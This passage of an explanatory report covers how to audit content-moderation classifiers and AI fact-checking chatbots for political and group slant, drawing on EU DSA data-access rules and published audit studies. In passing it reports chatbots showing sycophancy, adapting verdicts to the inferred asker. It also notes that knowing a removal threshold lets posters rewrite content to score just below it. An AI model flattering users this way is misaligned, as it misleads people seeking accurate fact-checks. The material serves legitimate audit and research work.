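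The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a *reasoned request*, which states what the platform must provide, how, and by when. The platform might transfer the data, or the researcher might have to work inside a secure computing environment from which nothing can be copied.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds either that it does not have the data or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. A platform could raise the second objection to a request for thresholds, because anyone who knows the score at which it removes posts can keep rewriting a post until it scores just below that. However, the Commission's regulation states that commercial considerations should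 lead to a different means of access, not automatic refusal. A regulator could therefore let researchers see the thresholds in a secure environment and publish only error rates.

If the regulator rejects the platform's proposed changes, the platform can ask for mediation. The regulator may decline, and the platform pays if it goes ahead. Adding up the time limits gives some idea of how long a reluctant company could hold out:

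| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Regulator assesses the application | 80 working days |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform requests mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

That comes to about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays or extensions. The platform can also go to court at any point. An auditor who wants data during an election campaign would need to apply most of a year ahead, before knowing which rumours or rule changes will matter.

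Once researchers have access, the platform must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs, and may not add its own restrictions on standard analytical tools. But the researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers or reuse them in a second project. This is a weakness for research on slant, because people who dislike a result will want to check it. Another team would have to file its own application and go through the same wait.

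Data protection law also makes audits harder, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, which are the attributes a slant audit compares. Applicants must name a legal basis for using such data and show that they have assessed the risks. On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The guidelines have chapters on recommender systems, minors and risk assessment but none on research access, so applicants still have to work out the requirements from the GDPR and the Commission's regulation. Auditors can reduce the problem by studying politicians and parties, whose political affiliation is public, though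 platforms may treat ordinary users differently.

### What a slant auditor should ask for

The Commission's regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several suit a slant audit well, including data on automated moderation systems, changelogs, archives of moderated content and the results of tests that platforms run before launching a feature. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. Bruns describes the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial, but auditors can request data that a catalogue omits if they can describe it well enough.

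| What to request | What it allows the auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Scores for a random sample of all posts, including those the platform left up | Have independent raters judge the posts, then estimate both error rates for each side |
| Thresholds for each language, country and type of account, with dates | See whether the same score led to different treatment |
| Decision logs, with the rule applied, the action taken, whether a person or a program decided, and any appeal | Find the stage at which a difference arises |
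| Every version of the written policy, the classifier and any system prompt, with dates | Compare decisions before and after a change |
| Results of the platform's own tests on new moderation features | Learn whether the company measured effects on different groups |

The sample in the first row should be random, because an archive of removed posts alone can't yield either error rate.

Auditors can also use scores to find a difference that doesn't show up in current decisions. Suppose each of two sides writes 1,000 acceptable posts. The classifier scores ten posts from each side above 0.9, and another 60 from side A but only 20 from side B between 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the platform wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts from each side, so an auditor who sees only decisions finds no difference. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.8 before an election, the false positive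 rates become 7% for A and 3% for B.

The regulator will ask whether the applicant needs each item of data. A request for every post on a platform over a year would probably fail. An auditor has a better case if they ask for a sample from the six weeks around an election and explain which of the error rates each field will help calculate.

### How the first applications have gone

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. Most sought data from social media platforms, on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but who thought regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. Four months later, Bruns found that no researcher had access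 yet. By then the 80-working-day limit had passed, or was about to pass, even for applications filed in mid-May.

*If at first you don’t succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, is the best public account of a failed data request. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, and a slant auditor would want similar material. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions.

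Some of the failures were in the paperwork. The researchers had not proved that they were eligible, although they were full-time employees of the two universities, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They had also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, security, why they needed data for the period requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. These problems arose even though two of the three researchers had taken part in a pilot exercise on Article 40.

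Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application for data access is a legal procedure and that universities should take responsibility for it, involving lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. They accept much of the blame because they applied before the regulators had issued most of their guidance. Their case leaves open whether a platform must hand over its internal enforcement guidelines, because the application never got far enough for TikTok to object. A small watchdog group without a legal department would find these requirements much harder to meet.

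Even after an application succeeds, a platform may be able to challenge the reasoned request in the Irish courts, and the regulator can end access later if researchers stop meeting the conditions, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors planning a study now would be wise to design it so that it still works if the non-public data never arrive.

### Company audits and yearly risk reports

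Article 37 of the DSA also requires each designated company to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it complies with the law. The company must also assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including those from its algorithms, and publish the results. An Article 37 auditor can see internal records, so the audit is a natural place to compare error rates between political sides or social groups.

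The DSA does not require such a comparison. A company has to consider its effects on free expression, non-discrimination and elections, but it can do that by describing its policies and safeguards. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of the reports and compared filings from twelve services. The four common topics they found in the 2026 filings were guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, the risks of generative AI, and scams. Political and group slant was not among them. Some reports had not yet appeared, and the search tool finds only exact words, so one of the reports could still contain a slant test. But a platform that had published its false positive rates by party would probably have attracted attention.

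The auditors sometimes go against their clients' wishes. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor could be equally firm about slant if the Commission asked companies to measure it, as it has asked them in detailed guidelines to protect minors.

The companies' separate transparency reports, which count their moderation decisions, do not fill the gap. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Ireland 2026* (2026) finds that the way platforms present these reports makes it more or less impossible to assess whether their moderation respects freedom of expression. It also finds that the DSA Transparency Database, which collects platforms' explanations of individual decisions, is largely descriptive and gives no basis for assessing moderation objectively.

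### Chatbots and companies that sell moderation

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms, according to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*. That brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Newly designated companies have four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT take effect in December 2026. From then on, vetted researchers should be able to request data on how ChatGPT answers people who ask whether a claim is true.

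How much data OpenAI must share is less certain. Bruns calls the label odd and attributes it to ChatGPT's search functions, since the DSA has no category for large AI services. OpenAI might therefore argue that its duty to share data covers only answers that draw on a web search. An auditor would want answers with and without a search, because comparing them helps to separate slant in the retrieved pages from slant in the model. Grok's public replies on X are less of a problem, since anyone can see them and X already has to share public data.

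A regulator can't send a reasoned request to a company that sells moderation software unless the company is itself a designated VLOP or VLOSE, because the Commission's regulation limits the term "data provider" to those services. If a large platform uses the vendor's classifier, researchers can ask the platform for the scores it received, the thresholds it chose and the actions it took. They probably can't get the vendor's training data, because the platform can truthfully say it doesn't have it. The audit could then show that the combined system is slanted, and perhaps that the scores were already slanted, but not what in the vendor's work caused the slant.

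Smaller platforms, such as a forum with five million European users, fall outside Article 40 altogether, even if they run the same classifier as Facebook. One vendor could pass the same slant to dozens of these sites, and researchers could not use Article 40 to obtain data from any of them. Their main alternative would be to test the vendor's API, for as long as the vendor allows it.

### The United Kingdom

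The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the British government to set up a similar framework, through which researchers could obtain platform data for studies of online safety, but the government has not yet done so. An expert taskforce reported on 9 September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

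Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says the taskforce wants three routes to data developed in parallel. For scraping, it proposes clearer guidance from regulators soon and a legal safe harbour later. For data donation, it wants common standards first and more continuous forms of donation afterwards. An independent body created by law would eventually handle data that neither method can reach. Its funding, powers over platforms and technical design are still undecided, so it will not help with audits planned for the near future.

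The framework also may not cover audits for slant. The EU's list names elections, free expression and non-discrimination. The British power concerns "online safety", which less clearly includes a study of whether a platform labels one party's false claims more often than another's. British researchers can use Article 40 from outside the EU, but only for research that contributes to understanding risks inside it.

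### The United States and legal risks to auditors

The United States has no general law requiring platforms to share data with researchers. Senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill that would do this, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. American auditors therefore depend on public pages, volunteers, paid interfaces and whatever data platforms choose to release.

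Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It does not regulate how social media companies moderate posts, and it gives outside researchers no right to data. A vendor can help show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations to the agency, and these would be valuable to an auditor if the agency released them. The order's definition of neutrality is a poor standard for an audit because its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so an auditor who adopted it would already have taken a side.

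Breaking a platform's terms of service carries some legal risk, though in the United States it may not be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The judge held that violating a website's terms does not by itself break that law. This was one trial court's decision, and a company can still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

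Marsh and Seiling write that X has been the most aggressive in suing researchers. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraping in its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even an unsuccessful suit can be very expensive for a small organisation, and a threat may be enough to stop a study. AlgorithmWatch, the research group where Marsh works, ended an Instagram study in 2021 after Facebook threatened it. Volunteers had donated data to that study through a browser extension, so data donation does not remove the risk.

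Marsh and Seiling describe a worry that researchers who sign a platform's terms to get official access may face extra liability if they also scrape it. An auditor who plans to do both should have a lawyer read the terms before anyone signs. In the EU, the Commission's decision on X gives researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12) a defence, but it does not bind American courts.

Researchers in Europe have also come under pressure from the US government. The House Judiciary Committee published documents that named European disinformation researchers, including people associated with Democracy Reporting International, and the United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues. In the Berlin case, X's lawyers argued that Democracy Reporting International's research was itself election interference.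 An auditor who studies political slant should expect similar accusations and plan from the start how to protect junior staff and the volunteers who donate their data.

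## Testing a system with matched inputs

Anyone who can submit text to a verdict system can test it for slant by writing a *matched pair*, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, such as the speaker's party, and comparing the verdicts. If both versions deserve the same verdict and the system keeps treating one worse, different base rates can't explain it, because the auditor wrote equal numbers of each. This is usually a *black-box audit*, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, not the model or its instructions.

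### Building the test

The auditor first chooses a feature to vary. Each kind of feature has its own ways of spoiling a pair.

| Feature | Example of a pair | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's party | The same claim from a Republican and a Democratic mayor | The claim is about the mayor's own record |
| Target group | "My Muslim neighbour runs the bakery" and "My Christian neighbour runs the bakery" | One version matches a stereotype or a recent news story |
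| Cited source | The same statistic credited to a left-wing and a right-wing think tank | Only one of them really published it |
| Wording | "Estate tax" and "death tax" | The loaded word changes what the sentence claims |

Names can suggest age, sex and ethnicity as well as party, so an auditor testing the effect of party should state the party outright or use many different names on each side.

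People from both sides should then read every pair and judge whether the two versions deserve the same verdict and whether either sounds unnatural. The auditor drops the pairs that fail, which may be most of them. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) swapped words in 3,677 German claims and kept only 930 pairs, each of which two annotators, one after the other, had accepted as factually equivalent.

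A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether seven commercial language models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. As a *positive control*, they gave the same poster either no fact-check history or two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. All seven models judged the claim more likely to be false when the poster had the two false posts, so the profile was affecting their answers. But when the researchers asked for a one-word verdict, the poster's record barely changed the answers of three models. For those three, finding no gap between jobs in the one-word verdicts would have been weak evidence that they treated jobs equally.

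The researchers also swapped the poster's star sign to see how large a gap a meaningless detail could produce. This comparison matters when effects are small. In their tests on open models, training shifted reactions to a favourite-colour emoji about as much as it shifted reactions to the poster's job.

The auditor should shuffle the queries, so that a model update halfway through affects both versions equally, and start a new conversation for each one, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Each query should also be repeated, because a verdict can change between runs, and in a single pair such a change could easily look like slant. AlDahoul and Zaki submitted the same true-or-false questions to the Claude models twice, and 3–4% of the verdicts changed. Over 800 claims these changes largely cancelled out, and both runs gave the same gap between jobs.

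### A fact-check pair and a moderation pair

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot doubts Republicans more than Democrats. One test claim is "The county closed three of its ten libraries last year." The poster's profile reads "Republican county commissioner" in one version and "Democratic county commissioner" in the other. For each version, the auditor asks the chatbot five times whether the claim is true or false and takes the majority verdict.

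One pair of claims about library closures proves little, even if the chatbot calls only the Republican version false, because the model may associate library closures with one party. So the auditor writes 400 pairs on many subjects, half of them true and half false. In 352 pairs, both versions get the same verdict. In 32, the chatbot calls only the Republican version false, and in 16 only the Democratic one. The verdict depends on party in 12% of pairs, but these differences go in both directions, so the net gap is 16 pairs, or 4 percentage points. Whether chance could produce a gap this size depends on the sample, as a later section explains.

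The auditor should also look at the true and false claims separately, because they can reveal different kinds of slant. If the extra 16 verdicts all concern true claims, the chatbot is wrongly discrediting Republicans. If they all concern false claims, the chatbot is correct about the Republican versions but is failing to flag the same falsehoods in the Democratic versions.

Suppose a platform bans calls to exclude people from public life because of their religion. To test its moderation classifier, the auditor needs one matched pair of inputs that the rule allows and one that it forbids, and submits both pairs. The scores here are invented.

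| Post | Muslim version | Christian version |
|---|---|---|
| "My … neighbour is running for the school board" (allowed) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| "Keep … off the school board" (forbidden) | 0.92 | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes a harmless post about a Muslim but keeps the same post about a Christian. At 0.8, it makes no mistakes. At 0.9, it removes a forbidden post about Muslims but keeps the same post about Christians. The same classifier can therefore seem slanted against posts about Muslims, even-handed, or less protective of Christians, depending on the threshold the customer sets. Auditors who test a vendor's API should publish the scores as well as the results at several thresholds.

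### Group names in commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such test of moderation services. They audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries, using four collections of text already labeled for hate speech.

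For the matched pairs, they used perturbation analysis, which changes one term and measures how far the score moves. They chose 34 pairs of neutral terms, each naming a marginalised group and the corresponding dominant group. They put these into simple template sentences, which gave 25,738 pairs, and into real posts from the HateXplain dataset, which gave another 9,190.

Templates avoid stereotypes, so the two versions are more likely to be equivalent, but few people write that way. Real posts sound natural, but changing a group's name can change the meaning of the rest of the post. Harmless examples were also scarce in HateXplain, where annotators had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral terms for marginalised groups.

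Terms for most of the marginalised groups received higher hate scores than terms for the dominant groups, though some gaps were small. Terms for LGBTQ people had the strongest effect, which appeared in every service. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Amazon's service had the largest gaps overall, for Muslims and Jews. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and terms for Latinos usually scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased.

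The gaps in scores were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum, so a group's name can't raise its score much. An auditor who averaged the two kinds would understate the risk to legitimate speech.

The researchers also calculated ordinary error rates, which did not always match the results of the swaps. Google's service made many mistakes on posts about Muslims, so Hartmann and colleagues expected "Muslim" to raise its scores sharply, but it did not. They suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have caused the mistakes. A swap tests only the words that the auditor changes, so an auditor who finds no gap for "Muslim" should also test the words that usually appear with it.

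All five services had trouble with *implicit hate speech*, which demeans a group without using slurs. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection that includes such sentences, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft 63.9% and Amazon 51.9%. Google missed 35.5%, but wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. The paper gives a miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI, but this doesn't fit the accuracy it reports for the same test, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

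Perspective's result depends partly on the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence picked at random, Perspective would score the hateful one higher 82.9% of the time, so its scores separate the two groups fairly well. A customer who chose a lower threshold would catch more of the hateful sentences but also wrongly flag more harmless ones.

Two of the researchers read 928 of the mistakes to see what kinds of harmless speech the services had flagged. Between 6% and 9% of each service's mistakes involved *counter-speech*, in which people quote or answer hate speech to oppose it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, accounted for 10% of OpenAI's mistakes, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's.

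These percentages are shares of each service's mistakes, so the 10% for OpenAI's service isn't the rate at which it wrongly flags reclaimed slurs, and the low share for Google's doesn't mean it handles them well. Google's service made so many other mistakes, especially on plain descriptive sentences, that any one category would make up a small share. The two readers also judged some of the "mistakes" correct, including 13% of Perspective's, because they considered the posts hateful despite the original labels.

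### Testing a filter inside the platform

A vendor's score doesn't show what a platform does with a post. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing a filter on the platform that uses it, the live-streaming site Twitch. Twitch offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back chat messages, and each streamer sets how strict it is.

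The researchers created their own channels, with no other viewers, so that no ordinary user would see the hateful messages. One bot posted messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third collected Twitch's notices about what AutoMod had blocked and why. The researchers sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. It caught only 6% and 7% of the messages in two collections of implicit hate.

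To find out what AutoMod was reacting to, the team took 110 hateful messages it had let through and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. A matched pair only requires that both versions deserve the same verdict, and these do because both break Twitch's rules, even though they are not equally offensive.

For the opposite test, the researchers had GPT-4o write sentences that used 20 sensitive terms, none of them slurs, in educational or empowering contexts. Twitch's guidelines allow words that might otherwise break its rules when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at the "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Real users may write differently from GPT-4o, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary chat. Still, the two tests together are strong evidence that AutoMod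 depends heavily on particular words. It will block many legitimate messages that use sensitive terms in positive or educational ways, but few bigoted messages that avoid slurs.

Shukla and colleagues also checked whether the order of messages mattered. They sent 100 hateful messages, of which AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed the same messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. So an auditor can compare messages on Twitch without worrying much about their order, but would need to run a separate check for a chatbot that remembers the conversation.

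Some messages never appeared in the chat, and Twitch sent no AutoMod notice about them. Most contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removes these before AutoMod sees them. The missing messages included 54.8% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, but only 6.1% of those about disability. An auditor with access only to AutoMod would have missed these removals.

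Twitch repeatedly banned the bots during the study, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Other sites would be harder to test this way. The researchers considered 43 large platforms and found that only Twitch and Reddit offered both private test areas and advanced moderation tools.

### Loaded words in political claims

Political slant can also enter through vocabulary. In German, "economic refugee" is more common on the right, and "person seeking protection" on the left. Jakob and colleagues tested whether such words change a fact-check. They took real claims from news articles, tweets and fact-checks, replaced one word in each with a politically loaded alternative, and asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 whether each version was true. Each model judged every version three times. The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction to be objective.

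Five annotators marked whether each replacement moved the claim to the left or the right and whether the word was *judgmental*, meaning it contained an opinion. One judgmental word was *Dreckschleudern*, roughly "dirt slingers", for coal power plants.

Judgmental wording mattered more than political direction. It made all six models more likely to call a claim false, with or without the instruction to be objective. Political direction had a significant effect in only three models, and the effect was not always the same. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social questions and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 3.3 70B favoured left-leaning wording overall with the plain prompt, but right-leaning wording on economic claims when the researchers asked it to be objective. An auditor who used only one of these prompts could have reported a slant in either direction, depending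 on the prompt.

A test for political slant works better if it pairs a judgmental left-wing word with an equally judgmental right-wing one, or two neutral words with each other. If an auditor compares "coal power plants" with "dirt slingers" and the second version does worse, the model could be slanted against environmentalists, or it could react the same way to insults from the right. The original claims may also have been in the models' training data, in which case any change could make them look less true. Comparing two altered versions avoids this problem.

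The finding about political direction is weaker than the one about judgmental words. The annotators often disagreed about which way a word leaned (their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a political questionnaire, all of them scored as libertarian and most as economically left-wing. If they misclassified many words, a real political effect could go undetected.

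Refusals also complicate an audit. Llama 4 Maverick gave no usable answer to 15% of the plain prompts and 92% of the prompts that asked for objectivity. The researchers reasonably left those objectivity results out of the analysis, but an auditor should still count refusals for each side, because a model that refuses to check one party's claims can be slanted even if every verdict it gives is fair.

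Two chatbot replies can reach the same verdict but favour different sides through their wording. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several signs of this. A reply may use "stated" for one politician and "claimed" for another, or hedge heavily about facts that are inconvenient for one side but state the other side's inconvenient facts flatly. To compare replies fairly, the auditor should hide names and parties before human raters see the text.

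### Who is speaking and who is asking

AlDahoul and Zaki cite earlier experiments in which language models judged the same words differently depending on the named source, or on the speaker's gender or party. In their own experiment, they found that occupation had little effect. In October 2026 they sent each of the seven commercial models about 36,000 requests using PolitiFact claims, changing the poster's job between versions, for example from line cook to accountant. None of the models judged claims more harshly when the poster had a lower-status job. After correcting for the number of models tested, they found a difference only in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more lenient towards lower-status posters by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale.

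Matched-input tests found more suspicion of lower-status posters than of higher-status ones in two open models that had gone through similar training. In one, Tülu-3 70B, training increased the gap by less than one percentage point. Another model, which Meta built from the same starting point, showed no such change. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same starting point.

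The same paper includes a smaller test of party, using 552 politically neutral claims. The researchers described the poster as a "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", or gave no party. Training shifted Tülu-3 70B's verdicts against Republicans relative to Democrats by up to about 2.5 percentage points, while those of another open model, OLMo-2 32B, moved about one point in the opposite direction. In three model families, a post with a Democratic label was less likely to get a "false" verdict than one with no label. This could reflect favour towards Democrats, or the models may treat people who openly state a party as more credible.

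A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three standard sets of political questions and changed only the stated identity of the person asking. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such audits partly measure *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user. The study did not test fact-checking, and models may adapt less when a question has a factual answer. Still, an auditor who writes like an academic researcher could get different verdicts than an angry voter would.

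The auditor can vary the party of both the speaker and the asker, so that each claim has four versions, one for each combination. If the chatbot treats a claim more skeptically when the speaker is a Republican, whoever is asking, it is slanted against Republicans. If it treats a claim more skeptically when the speaker and asker are from different parties, it is flattering the asker, and users in each party will see a chatbot that agrees with them.

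### Choosing and trusting sources

A chatbot that searches the web can be slanted in which sources it finds or in how much weight it gives them, and the two need separate tests.

An auditor can test how a chatbot chooses sources by submitting matched claims and comparing the pages it retrieves. In the experiment by Bakke and Heggelund, described earlier, the instruction to support or refute a claim also changed the order of the documents. The rankings of the documents that both versions retrieved had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Order could matter in a product that uses only the first few results. But the verdicts in that experiment changed little, so an auditor who finds different sources should check whether the verdicts also differ before calling the system slanted.

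To test whether a model favors news outlets of one political leaning, an auditor can give it the same article under a left-leaning outlet's name and then under a right-leaning one's. If the model rates the article as more reliable under one name, the outlet's name is affecting the rating. The two outlets should have similar records for accuracy, since a difference in their records could justify a difference in the ratings. Jakob and colleagues mention research in which ChatGPT and Gemini rated left-leaning news sources as more reliable, although the reference they give was published before either chatbot existed. Even if the finding is right, it would not establish slant, because the left-leaning sources in that sample may have been more reliable.

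### Vendors' own tests of even-handedness

AI companies now test their own chatbots with matched prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One request might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the two answers on whether they were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused.

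| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic later reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A Claude model graded its own answers and those of its competitors, which may have biased the grades in its favor. It didn't rank itself first, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models may have agreed more often because they grade more consistently or because they share the same biases. A politically balanced group of human graders would be a better check.

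A model with a high score could still be an unfair fact-checker. The test's prompts are mostly requests for essays, arguments, stories and jokes, and a model could write equally good essays for both parties while being quicker to call one party's claims false. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence strongly supports one side of a question, an honest model will produce a weaker case for the other side and may lose points for it.

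OpenAI's own evaluation, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. That design is better suited to testing whether a loaded question shifts the answer towards the user's side.

Outsiders can repeat much of Anthropic's test because the company released the prompts and the grading instructions. They can run the prompts on newer models, use a different grader, or add topics from another country. They should also write their own pairs, since any developer can train a model to do well on a public set. Small differences between models deserve little attention because, according to Anthropic, results can vary between runs by somewhat more than its reported margins of error.

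### When the API and the product differ

Auditors usually prefer an API because a program can send thousands of queries through it. But most people use an app or website, which may add a system prompt, a web search, the user's past conversations or further filters. A result from the API may not apply to the app or website even when both use the same model.

For the scores in the table above, for example, Anthropic tested its own models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also found that a system prompt can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so GPT-5's 89% does not measure ChatGPT as people use it. Companies that build on Claude through the API don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of political neutrality, so a fair result on Claude's own website does not show that a fact-checking service using the same model is fair.

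Web search can make an even larger difference. Bakke and Heggelund had a small Llama model judge 500 claims without any retrieved evidence, and it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them. The full system, with retrieval, gave that answer for only 12. The two versions agreed on 31% of the claims, so an audit of the model alone would have predicted the system's verdicts poorly.

An auditor can measure how much the app and the API differ by entering perhaps 100 matched pairs in both on the same day, and repeating each set. Suppose that two API runs agree on 96% of verdicts, two app runs on 95%, and the app and the API on only 80%. Random variation can't easily explain the lower figure, so the auditor should not use API results to describe the app. The app and the API may still show the same gap between parties, so the auditor should compare those gaps as well as the individual verdicts.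 A mismatch usually results from ordinary product design, though a company could also deliberately show auditors something different from what users see.

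## Analysing the verdicts a live system has given

A live system's past verdicts show which posts it judges in practice, how many, and what happens to them, whereas matched inputs show how it responds to text that an auditor wrote. But the posts did not reach the system at random, so a gap in verdicts between two sides may come from how the posts were selected.

### What the record shows and what it hides

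Real posts include material that an auditor would not think to invent. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled pictures of older wars, which spread on social media while X users were asking Grok to check claims. A set of test claims written a month earlier would not have included this material.

The record can also show how much harm a slanted verdict could do. A removal hides a post from everyone, while few people may see a chatbot's reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) took a random sample of Grok's replies on X from March to May 2025 and found that they rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

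Posts that nobody asked about, or that a filter never selected, have no verdict, so an auditor can measure error rates only among the posts that the system checked.

Deletions then remove some of the posts. Bobek and colleagues began with 452,045 posts and ended with 169,137 complete pairs of a question and Grok's reply. They dropped some threads on purpose, but others were incomplete because users had deleted posts or restricted their accounts. If people on one side are quicker to delete posts that Grok calls false, Grok will look more lenient towards that side than it was.

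The record rarely shows why somebody asked. "Is this true?" can be a sincere question, a joke or a way to embarrass an opponent, and people with different motives ask about different posts.

### Fact-checks that users requested from Grok and Perplexity

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Bobek and colleagues put the share for Grok at 17.8%, but they included every language and had a language model classify the purpose of each question. Auditors should publish the rule they use to pick out fact-check requests, because another rule could produce a different sample.

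The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. That 64.0% is far below the 97.9% agreement found for tweets with several professional fact-checks. However, the two studies measured agreement differently, and users probably also ask about vague or half-joking posts that a professional would skip.

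The versions of Grok available through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. An auditor who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how often the bot people were using on X agreed with fact-checkers.

Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which fits the higher number of Community Notes on Republican posts.

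The two bots come from different companies and attract different users, yet both show a gap in the same direction. This makes it hard to attribute the gap to one company's choices or to Democrats sending in their opponents' posts. The bots may still share a bias, for instance if they rely on the same news outlets. Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok still draws on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

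The gap doesn't show that either bot is slanted, because users chose which posts to check. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. Users ask about 80 false and 120 true posts by Republicans, but 40 false and 160 true posts by Democrats. A bot that makes no mistakes will rate 40% of the Republican posts it checks as inaccurate, compared with 20% of the Democratic ones. The whole gap comes from which posts users asked about, since both parties' supporters write false posts at the same rate. Selection could also hide a real slant.

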